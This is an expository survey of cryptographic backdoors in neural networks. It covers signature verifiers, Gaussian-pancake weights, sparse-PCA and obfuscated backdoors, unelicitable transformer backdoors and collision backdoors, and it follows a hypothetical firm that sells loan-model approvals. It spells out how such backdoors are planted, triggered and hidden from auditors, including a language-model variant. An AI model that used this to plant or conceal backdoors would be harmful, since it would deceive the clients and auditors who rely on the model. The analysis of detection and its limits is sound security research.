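In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They placed a signature verifier beside ResNet-18, a standard image network, and hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.26 per cent on clean pictures and 0.80 per cent on pictures carrying the hidden message and signature. On ImageNet, the figures were 80.11 and 1.03 per cent. The backdoor did not activate if the signature was even one pixel out of place.

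An Ed25519 signature needs 512 bits, which fit into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. A signature from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into the larger ImageNet pictures. On those pictures, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification. A client who timed the model might notice the delay, although the definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers.

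This backdoor is weaker than the 2022 construction in one respect. The signed message contains only a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's true label, so anyone who obtains one trigger could copy its message and signature into another picture. Ngo and colleagues describe the backdoor as non-replicable, but their proof works only if the signature covers the whole input, as it does in the 2022 version.

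They also used the verifier to protect a model's owner in three ways. For a watermark, the owner assigns deliberately wrong labels to 100 pictures of handwritten digits, and the model returns those labels only when valid signatures accompany the pictures. For authentication, the model scrambles its answers unless the user supplies a valid key. For usage tracking, each of 100 simulated customers receives a copy that returns a different set of labels for the same pictures, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

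| Use | What the accuracy measures | Valid signature or key (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Without a match (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Owner's labels on the 100 pictures | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% |
| Authentication | True labels on ordinary test pictures | 92.26% / 80.11% | 9.91% / 0.09% |
| Usage tracking | One customer's labels on the 100 pictures | 100% / 100% | 10.04% / 0.10% on average, for another customer's labels |

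The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the verifier supplies the answer whenever it accepts. They show that the software works as designed, but a thief is more likely to attack the verifier. In the watermark scenario, the thief has stolen the model, perhaps with malware or an insider's help, and may be able to delete the verifier. The paper's proof that the watermark persists assumes that the thief alters the classifier but not the verifier. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes assume an adversary who can only query the model, and that the watermark does not stop someone from training a copy on the model's answers. Bogdanov and colleagues propose an ownership proof that uses a planted vector and needs no separate verifier.

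In both the watermark and the attack, a valid signature overrides the classifier. If a verification routine were found in the loan model, the bank could not tell from the routine alone whether Snoogle had put it there to sell approvals or to prove that it had made the model.

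## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training

A signature backdoor adds a verification routine to the network, and anyone who reads the weights may find it. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds nothing to the network. Snoogle trains a network with exactly the layout the bank ordered, using the prescribed algorithm and data, and cheats only in how it draws the algorithm's random numbers.

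### Random Fourier features

The algorithm, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, goes by the name of random Fourier features. It produces a network with a single hidden layer of m units. For each unit i, it draws a list of weights gᵢ, one per input coordinate, from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It also draws a phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. These numbers then stay fixed. Given an input x, the unit computes the feature

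φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of each weight in gᵢ times the matching coordinate of x. The cosine completes one period each time this sum grows by 1. The classifier returns the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x), and training sets only the output weights w.

The method works because inputs that lie close together get similar features, so output weights fitted to one record can also work for its neighbours. The backdoor works with any way of fitting w, even if the bank insists on one that guards against adversarial examples.

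### Shifting every cosine by half a period

Snoogle first draws a backdoor key, bk, which is a list of numbers the same length as an input. It then draws each gᵢ from a distorted normal distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. It does the rest of the training honestly.

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input. The inner product becomes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩, so the cosine moves by some whole number of periods, k, plus half a period:

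cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π(k + ½)) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the classifier reverses its answer.

In a small example, the inputs have two coordinates and the key is (1, 1). The network has two units with weight vectors (0.8, −0.3) and (−0.9, 2.4). Both phases are 0, and the output weights are 0.6 and −0.8. The inner products of the weight vectors with the key are 0.5 and 1.5.

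| Input | Inner products | Features | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application (0.5, 0.2) | 0.34 and 0.03 | −0.54 and 0.98 | −1.11 | Refuse |
| Trigger (1.5, 1.2) | 0.84 and 1.53 | 0.54 and −0.98 | 1.11 | Approve |

In an honest network, the inner products with this key would have varied fractional parts, so adding the key would shift each cosine by a different amount, with no predictable effect on the sum.

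The inner products are only approximately half-integers. If each is within δ of a half-integer, each feature is within 2πδ of the negative of its original value. When the output weights have Euclidean norm 1, the weighted sum is within 2πδ√m of the negative of its original value. Snoogle can make δ smaller than any chosen power of 1/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The answer therefore flips unless the original sum was extremely close to zero, which is why the theorem needs an assumption about inputs near the boundary.

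Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant that uses whole numbers instead of half-integers. Adding the key then leaves every feature unchanged, so two very different applications get the same score.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

Each list of weights can be treated as a point in space. Honestly generated lists form a round cloud, densest at the centre. Snoogle's lists form the same cloud cut into thin parallel sheets at right angles to the key, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length 20, the sheets are 1/20 apart, which is close compared with the cloud's standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

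The claim that nobody can see the sheets rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of n standard normal numbers. Either each z is an independent random number between 0 and 1, or it is the fractional part of

γ⟨y, s⟩ + e

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is at least 2√n and e is a little normal noise. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of the two cases it faces. The pancakes come from keeping only those y whose z falls close to ½, with γs as the key.

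Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that anyone who could solve this problem could also find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. So random instances of the problem, which a backdoor needs, are hard if finding such vectors is hard in the worst case.

The proof of white-box undetectability starts by supposing that a tester could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Given a batch of points from either the round cloud or the pancakes, we could use them as the first layer and complete the training as usual. Points from the round cloud would produce an honest network, and points from the pancakes a backdoored one, so the tester could tell us where the points came from. The proof still holds if the tester has the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle used, since those numbers are just the weights and phases already in the network. Snoogle loses its opportunity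 to plant the backdoor only if someone else supplies the random numbers, as in the scheme that Alam and Saalmann describe.

Spectral tests, like the one by Tran and colleagues, look for directions in which data varies unusually, but they find nothing here. For a key of length 20, cutting a bell curve into slices 0.05 apart moves some points slightly outwards and others slightly inwards, and the variance along the key matches the honest variance of 1 to more than 3,000 decimal places. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite proofs that algorithms relying only on averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. A tester with unlimited time could still try directions until every inner product landed near a half-integer, so the backdoor is not statistically undetectable.

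Snoogle can limit the key to d^(1/c) of the d coordinates, for any whole number c, and draw the other weights from an ordinary normal distribution. The key's length is then 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 2, a trigger changes 100 coordinates of the input and moves it a distance of 20. With c = 4, it changes only 10 coordinates and moves the input a distance of about 6. But the hidden problem then has only 10 dimensions, and short vectors in 10-dimensional lattices are easy to find. The theorem holds for every c as d grows, but at any realistic size the proof gives no assurance that a backdoor with a very small trigger is undetectable.

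### What the key is worth

Activate adds the same key every time, so subtracting a single application from its trigger reveals the key. A bank that has both can confirm the backdoor by checking that this difference has a near-half-integer inner product with every list of weights. Two triggers made from different applications reveal less, because subtracting one from the other cancels the key.

Even with the key, the bank cannot recognise triggers from the network's response. Subtracting the key from a trigger reverses the answer, but subtracting it from an honest application does too, because the negative of a half-integer is also a half-integer. To tell a trigger from an honest application, the bank has to know what real applications look like. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, the verification routine identifies the triggers.

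Bogdanov and colleagues' more basic objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, is that this construction's backdoor strength (the key holder's lead over the best efficient attacker without the key) is less than one.

A rough calculation suggests that an attacker without the key can flip the label by altering fewer coordinates than the key holder does. Changing one coordinate of an application by 1 shifts each unit's inner product by that unit's weight for the coordinate. These weights are different random numbers, so the cosines change by unrelated amounts. Unless training has fitted the output weights to inputs near that application, the new label is close to a coin toss. The attacker can therefore try a few such changes and keep one that works, while the key holder in the example above has to alter 100 coordinates. The key is still useful because it works on every application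 without trial and error.

The same sensitivity makes triggers easy to notice. For honest weights, the similarity between two inputs' features shrinks as e^(−2π²r²) with the distance r between them, and at r = ½ it is only 0.7 per cent of its maximum. For the classifier to learn anything, the bank must scale its records so that similar applicants are less than ½ apart. A key of length 20 would then move an application far outside the usual range, and a simple check for outliers might stop it.

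So the backdoor's stealth in practice depends on how the client prepares the data. *CryptoBackdoor*, the code for a KDD 2026 paper that re-examines this stealth in practical random-feature learning, compares accuracy under different kinds of preprocessing. In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), Thomas van Harskamp built working versions of this backdoor and the one described next, and reported no loss of accuracy from either.

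### A version with ReLU units

The same method works for other random layers if someone can find a distribution that looks like the original but has a usable secret. In the 2022 paper's other example, each unit computes ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the classifier approves an application if the average over all units exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. Snoogle draws the weights gᵢ from a distribution with extra variance along a secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with only k non-zero coordinates. The variance along ν is 1 + θ, while the variance in every perpendicular direction remains 1. Changing x to x + λν, for some number λ, triggers the backdoor.

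If ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ has standard deviation σ, its ReLU averages σ/√(2π). Suppose that x has length 1 and no component along ν, and that θ = 1 and λ = 2. The trigger raises the variance of the inner product from 1 to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so the average triples from about 0.40 to about 1.20. The application then passes any threshold below that. This backdoor can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse.

The honest network is nearly useless as a classifier, though. With many units, every input of length 1 produces an average of about 0.40, so the threshold can barely distinguish between them. Even without the key, adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises the average to 0.89. The key makes a difference only for thresholds between 0.89 and 1.20, which ordinary inputs don't reach. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for this version and say they made no effort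 to optimise it.

This backdoor is undetectable if sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is computationally hard. Sparse PCA here means deciding whether a cloud of points is round or stretched along an unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. A stretched cloud has extra variance in that direction, unlike the pancakes, but a spectral test can still miss it. With 10,000 units and 10,000 coordinates, chance alone spreads the measured variances between roughly 0 and 4, so a true variance of 2 does not stand out.

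A tester can also measure the variance of each coordinate separately. If ν has 100 equal non-zero coordinates and θ = 1, the stretch adds 0.01 to the variance of each, which is less than the typical sampling error of 0.014. If ν has only 10, the stretch adds 0.1 to each, and the tester easily detects them. A trigger that changes fewer coordinates therefore needs a smaller stretch to stay hidden, and a larger λ to compensate.

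The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose any two of n people know each other with probability ½. Someone may then have secretly picked k of them and introduced them all to one another. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this happened if k is well below √n.

This supports a weaker guarantee than the lattice problems do. The tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but it need not become negligible, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound. The ReLU backdoor therefore does not meet the strict definition of white-box undetectability.

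### Hiding the secret under added noise

Training does not change the single hidden layer in the 2022 constructions, but it changes every layer of a modern classifier, so a backdoor there has no known distribution of honestly trained weights to imitate. In May 2026, two papers tried to extend the stretched-cloud idea to these classifiers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, subtitled *Hiding Sparse Secrets in High Dimensions*, starts from a finished image classifier. The attacker leaves alone the early layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and alters some units in the last few layers. A chosen unit with weights w ends up with

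w + η + ξs

where η is independent normal noise on every weight, s is a secret sparse direction and ξ is a random coefficient. The trigger is a faint pattern that moves each colour value by at most 24 steps out of 255. It pushes the picture's features along the first secret direction, and each altered layer passes the signal on until it reaches the label that the attacker chose.

The theorem compares this model with one whose units have weights w + η, where η is the same noise without the secret. A tester who subtracts w is left with exactly the sparse PCA problem. If the secret is weak enough relative to the noise, every polynomial-time tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider.

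Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the comparison model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* answers that if the original classifier decides most inputs by a clear margin and the noise is small enough, the noisy comparison model gives almost exactly the same labels. A detector that judges models by their behaviour therefore has to pass the noisy model too. In experiments, the two models agreed on between 97.17 and 99.97 per cent of pictures. This is a fair answer for a platform that wants to reject only harmful models, but not for a client who wants to know whether anyone altered the weights after training, because the noise is itself an alteration and the theorem does not show that it is hard to detect.

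The experiments covered three kinds of network and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows the share of images with the trigger to which the networks assigned the attacker's label. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
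| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

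Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, achieved an average advantage of only 0.12. Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the full backdoor lowered ResNet-18's by between 7 and 9. A tester who knows how accurate the noisy model should be could usually distinguish it from the backdoored one with 1,000 labelled pictures. Several of the tested networks are therefore not undetectable in the theorem's sense, although this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers. The vision transformers come much closer to being undetectable. An attacker could also advertise the lower accuracy as normal.

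Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on 1 per cent of the training data for 20 rounds cut the attack's success rate on traffic signs from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed at 99 per cent or above for the small convolutional network and the vision transformer.

### Using a direction the network has already learned

A trained classifier must already contain directions that separate its classes, such as deer from horses. Eggen and colleagues, in the other paper from May 2026, use the direction that leads from one class to another inside the network as their secret direction, rather than a random one. They keep only its largest entries and stretch the weights of a late layer along it, without adding masking noise. They then search for a faint pattern that pushes pictures of the first class in the same direction.

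Eggen and colleagues prove nothing about detection for these networks. A tester would have to decide whether the weights came from the distribution that ordinary training produces or from a stretched version of it, and neither distribution is known. The researchers conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can reliably tell the two apart, even if the tester knows the direction and amount of stretching. Ordinary training also creates directions with unusually high variance, so they expect a detector to raise many false alarms. The conjecture assumes that the client cannot train clean models for comparison, and they cannot yet say how much stretching is safe from detection.

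They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, using 16 combinations of network and class pair. Between 85 and 100 per cent of images with the trigger received the intended label. Overall accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the transformer. Neural Cleanse, one of the three detectors used in the other paper, did not find the backdoor in any of the 16 cases.

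Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but their results were less uniform than this suggests. For one pair of tissue types, capping the largest weights in ResNet-18 reduced the attack's success rate from 88 to 35 per cent, not far above the 27 per cent that the same trigger achieved on a clean model.

That comparison with clean models matters for all 16 cases because it separates the effect of the altered weights from the effect of the trigger alone. For the vision transformer, the trigger that makes the model mistake one type of white blood cell for another almost never worked on the clean model but worked 89 per cent of the time after the alteration. The trigger that makes it mistake cars for trucks worked 95 per cent of the time on the altered model, but also 91 per cent of the time on the clean one.

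## Backdoors in models that contain obfuscated programs

None of the 2022 backdoors is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both. One approach they considered was obfuscation, scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works by reading it.

### What obfuscation promises

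An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. Ideally, people with the rewritten code could learn no more than people who could only query the program. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the weaker, workable goal that their proof did not rule out.

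The definition of iO applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It requires the obfuscated circuit to give the same output as the original on every input. It also requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no polynomial-time tester has more than a negligible advantage in telling their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose one program computes a² − b² and another computes (a + b)(a − b). The two always agree, so after obfuscation a reader cannot tell which formula the programmer used. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by searching through all programs, shortest first, and returning the first one that computes the required function, which would be the same program for both formulas. Achieving a similar effect in polynomial time is hard.

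Many cryptographers doubted that anyone could build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onwards, and others broke them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020), the graduate student Aayush Jain gave a talk on iO in 2018, and a listener told him he thought iO didn't exist. In 2020, Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied widely.

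The definition of iO applies only to circuits that agree on every input. A clean classifier and one with a signature backdoor disagree on some inputs that carry valid signatures, even though nobody without the signing key can find those inputs. An obfuscator could therefore satisfy the definition and still leave the two classifiers easy to tell apart. Goldwasser and colleagues thought obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without wrecking the classifier, but they considered the guarantees of iO too weak for white-box undetectability.

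Another obstacle was that an obfuscated loan classifier wouldn't look like anything natural training produces. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out this problem in a model that Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon had designed in 2021 using obfuscation. That model fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well.

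Kalavasis and colleagues overcome the first obstacle with a proof and the second by assuming that the client ordered an obfuscated model.

### A rule that may have no trigger

In this setting, an honest firm trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. Snoogle does the same but adds a backdoor rule to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

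The rule uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Snoogle picks a secret 128-bit seed, stretches it to 256 bits and stores the result in the circuit. When an application arrives, the rule reads a seed and a signature from the application's low-order bits. It checks that the seed stretches to the stored string and that the signature is valid for the application's high-order bits. If both checks succeed, the circuit returns the answer Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it returns the honest classifier's answer.

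To prove that nobody can detect this, Kalavasis and colleagues compare the honest and backdoored models with a third model, a dud. The dud contains the same rule, but its stored string is 256 truly random bits.

1. **From honest to dud.** There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings and only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed stretches to the dud's string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If none does, no input can satisfy the rule, and the dud computes exactly the same function as the honest circuit. The definition of iO then guarantees that no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
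2. **From dud to backdoored.** These models differ only in where the stored string came from. Suppose a tester could tell them apart. Given any 256-bit string, we could put it into the rule, obfuscate the circuit and run the tester, which would reveal whether the string was random or came from a seed. A secure generator rules this out.

A tester's advantage in telling the honest model from the backdoored one is at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps, so it is negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks doesn't help the tester, because it could do that conversion itself. The definition of iO requires circuits of equal size, so the honest firm must pad its circuit with idle gates, a detail the published proof leaves out.

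The signature check alone would not be enough, because every verification key has valid signatures. Triggers would therefore always exist, and the first step would fail. The seed check alone would hide the backdoor but make it replicable, because every trigger contains the same seed. With both checks, a customer who learns the seed still needs a new signature for each new application.

Kalavasis and colleagues add that obfuscation is essential for non-replicability because without it, anyone could read the secret signing key in the network. But the circuit they describe contains only the public verification key, so non-replicability does not seem to need obfuscation.

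Snoogle's triggers share a seed, so after confirming a few of them, the bank could look for the low-order bits they have in common and reject any later application that contains those bits. It still could not make triggers of its own.

### From networks to circuits and back

Circuits work on bits and networks on real numbers, so each conversion introduces a small error. Kalavasis and colleagues scale every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, write it as a binary fraction and keep the first k bits. They assume the network is L-Lipschitz, which here means that changing every coordinate by at most t changes the output by at most L × t. Dropping the later bits then changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 20, this bound is less than 0.0001.

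The conversion back produces a ReLU network, which cannot read bits exactly near the points where they change. For an input with n coordinates, the new network therefore evaluates 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and returns the median result. At least n + 2 of the copies avoid these points, so the correctly read copies always form a majority. For an application with 20 numbers, at least 22 of the 41 copies are read correctly.

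A trigger can be very close to the original application. If Snoogle keeps the first ten bits of each number, no number changes by more than about a thousandth of its range. But the remaining bits must hold a 128-bit seed and a signature. With a 512-bit signature, the total is 640 bits, or 32 for each of the 20 numbers. Few loan applications state an income that precisely, and rounding the figures would erase the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the input would also erase it. They reply that an attacker could modify the backdoor to get around any particular fix, and that their main contribution is to show that such vulnerabilities exist.

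### The claim about language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models, which take a text prompt and repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of one). The delivered program contains an honest model and a malicious one. It answers with the honest model but switches to the malicious one if the prompt contains the secret seed.

Text has no low-order bits to overwrite, so the seed must be hidden another way. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside a text, and a matching function that recovers the message. In their example, a standard spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. Hiding a random 128-bit seed this way would require 128 suitable words and misspell about 64 of them, which a reader would surely notice.

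If iO, one-way functions and a steganographic function all exist, the theorem guarantees that no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an obfuscated honest one, even with all the weights. It also guarantees that the backdoored model responds to a prompt containing the seed exactly as the malicious model would. It does not guarantee that such a prompt looks innocent or keeps its original meaning, because the definition of a steganographic function requires only that the hidden message can be recovered, which would be true even of a function that replaced the prompt with the seed.

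This version omits the signature, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to define non-replicability for language models. The equal-size requirement is also more burdensome here, because if the malicious model is as large as the honest one, an honest firm would have to pad its model to roughly twice its size.

### An honest model that nobody trains

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. A network that encodes an obfuscated circuit has different layers from an ordinary network and is enormously larger. If the bank ordered an ordinary network with a specified layout, it could reject Snoogle's by simply checking the layers and size.

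Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption that honest firms obfuscate by comparing it to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. They also suggest that a firm could hand over an obfuscated model while revealing no more than it would by answering queries. Barak and colleagues proved this impossible in general, and iO does not promise it. Still, Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient iO scheme is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, so a firm could not hide its program better with another method.

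However, iO is too inefficient to use in practice. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* mentions that early constructions increased a program's size from s to roughly s^10.92, later reduced to s⁵. At s⁵, a program with a million gates, which is small for a neural network, would grow to a size of roughly 10³⁰. Newer designs are more efficient, but *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still described iO as far from practical.

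Suegami belongs to an Ethereum Foundation project that is trying to change this. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. It described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables. For a program with very few input bits, a table of all the answers already hides everything except the function itself. The 64-bit minimum is still far below the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-10 picture.

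The assumptions may not last either. The 2020 construction relies partly on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the area is whether iO that resists quantum computers exists. They report that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. A bank that kept its obfuscated model might therefore be able to test it for a backdoor one day.

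The theorem therefore doesn't show that Snoogle can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained network. It does show that, if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient inspection of the weights can find backdoors in every kind of network. A detector for ordinary networks must exploit something about ordinary training, and nothing in the proof suggests that this is impossible. The bank can also refuse obfuscated models, but it would then turn away honest firms that want to protect their secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

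### Suspecting a backdoor without being able to activate it

Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, pursue a different property, unelicitability. A backdoor is unelicitable if no polynomial-time algorithm that has the whole model, but not the key, can find an input that activates it, except with negligible probability. They build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen and colleagues describe the resulting backdoor as unelicitable but not fully white-box undetectable.

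An auditor might therefore notice a strange structure in such a model and suspect a backdoor, but be unable to trigger it. The auditor could reject the model or try to remove the structure. But searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour, a common way to test language models, would not reveal what the backdoor does, however cleverly the auditor used the weights to guide the search. Finding nothing would therefore be no evidence that the model had no backdoor.

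The 2022 signature backdoor already had this property for classifiers, since finding an input that activates it amounts to forging a signature. The table compares what an inspector can do with each kind of backdoor, given the weights but no key or triggers.

| Backdoor | Can the inspector detect it? | Can the inspector activate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy rule with a fixed key | Yes | Yes, by reading the key in the model |
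| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Perhaps, by finding the verification routine | No |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No | Not with the key, but other small changes can flip the answer |
| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | No, if honest models are obfuscated too | No |
| Language model (Draguns and colleagues) | Perhaps | No |

Because the backdoor in the obfuscated classifier is undetectable, an inspector cannot find a trigger. Suppose a search could find triggers in the backdoored model. A tester with a copy of the original, unobfuscated classifier could run the search on any delivered model and compare the two models' outputs on the input it found. The outputs would sometimes differ if the delivered model had a backdoor and never if it didn't, so the search would provide a test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

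## Backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace in the weights

All the white-box backdoors described so far stay hidden only because the tester's computing power is limited. With unlimited time, a tester could find the hidden direction or seed and know that the trainer had cheated. In a 2026 ICML paper, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a statistically undetectable backdoor, meaning that even a tester with unlimited time and all the weights can do only slightly better than guess whether it is there. The backdoor works only in a restricted class of networks, and it doesn't flip labels.

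### Different inputs, nearly the same output

The triggers Snoogle sold are small changes to an application that reverse the model's answer. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after a change that should have mattered. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) showed that deep networks ignore a wide range of changes that are relevant to their task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) called inputs that exploit this "invariance-based adversarial examples", and found that defending a model against small changes that reverse its answer makes it more vulnerable to these inputs.

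Alam and Saalmann define a backdoor as the ability to find, for any input, a distant input with the same label. This ability is weak when there are only two labels, because a large share of all inputs have the same label as any given one. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore consider models that return a list of numbers, and they require the two inputs to produce nearly identical lists. Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding if the Euclidean distance between the model's outputs on them is at most δ.

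This definition does not require a visible difference between x and x′. The backdoor key is a list of +1s and −1s, which the key holder adds to the input. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, nobody would notice such a change, and a model would be right to give both pictures the same output. In a loan application, a change of one unit could add or remove a past default, which could justify a different output. If the permitted range allows it, the key holder can also add the key 50 times, which makes the inputs 50 times as far apart and the gap between the outputs at most about 50 times as large. But the holder can only add or subtract multiples of one random pattern, and otherwise cannot choose what the altered input looks like.

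### Three conditions on the network

The network computes g(Ax), where A is the first layer and g is everything after it.

- **A frozen, compressing first layer.** A is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer draws each weight from the standard normal distribution and never changes it.
- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** There are limits on how much g can stretch or shrink the distance between any two points.
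- **Whole-number inputs.** Each coordinate is an integer from a fixed range.

Engineers use random compressing layers because these layers approximately preserve distances between data points, as William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. Two inputs at distance r, chosen without looking at A, end up about r√m apart. Let κ be the distance between the two inputs after the first layer, divided by r√m. For an ordinary pair κ is close to 1, and for a collision it is close to 0.

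If inputs could be fractions, anyone could make κ exactly zero. Av = 0 is a system of m equations in n unknowns, so when m is smaller than n, basic algebra is enough to find a non-zero solution v. Adding v to any input leaves the output unchanged. Rounding v to whole numbers spoils the solution, and finding a good whole-number v is much harder.

The proof needs the condition on g. Because g cannot stretch distances much, a collision in the first layer remains a collision in the output. It also cannot shrink them much, so anyone who finds a collision in the output has also found one in A. The condition rules out ordinary ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, so the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, so a classifier that narrows to ten labels doesn't qualify.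 A network that produces embeddings (lists of numbers for other software to compare or classify) can qualify.

### Planting the key

In an honest first layer, the inner product of a row with any fixed list of n signs is normally distributed with standard deviation √n. Snoogle makes it tiny for one secret list:

1. Pick the key z, a list of n random signs.
2. For each row, draw a target b from the normal distribution with standard deviation √n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n.
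3. Draw the row a from the honest distribution, then add (b − ⟨a, z⟩)/n times z to it, so that its inner product with z is exactly b.
4. Train the later layers honestly.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe the third step as drawing the row conditioned on its inner product, which produces the same distribution as this shift. With four coordinates, suppose z = (1, −1, −1, 1), a = (0.9, 0.3, −0.5, 0.2) and b = 0.01. The inner product is 1.3, so Snoogle subtracts 0.3225 times z and gets (0.5775, 0.6225, −0.1775, −0.1225), whose inner product with z is 0.01. The correction is large because there are only four coordinates. With n = 20,000, the inner product is typically about 141, so Snoogle moves each weight by only about 0.007.

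To use the backdoor on any input x, Snoogle submits x + z. The first layer returns Ax + Az, which is almost Ax, so g gives almost the same output as it does for x. No input behaves oddly by itself, because the collision is a relation between two inputs. Anyone who sees both x and x + z can subtract one from the other to recover the key, as with the random Fourier features backdoor.

### Why honest first layers look the same

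It is tempting to think that the planted matrix has exactly the honest distribution, since z is random and each row is normal apart from one condition. But some matrices have more suitable sign vectors than others. Snoogle could have arrived at a given matrix through any of its suitable vectors, so a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to come up, compared with honest sampling. If N(A) is the number of sign vectors that A compresses to the required degree, then

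planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / (average of N over honest matrices)

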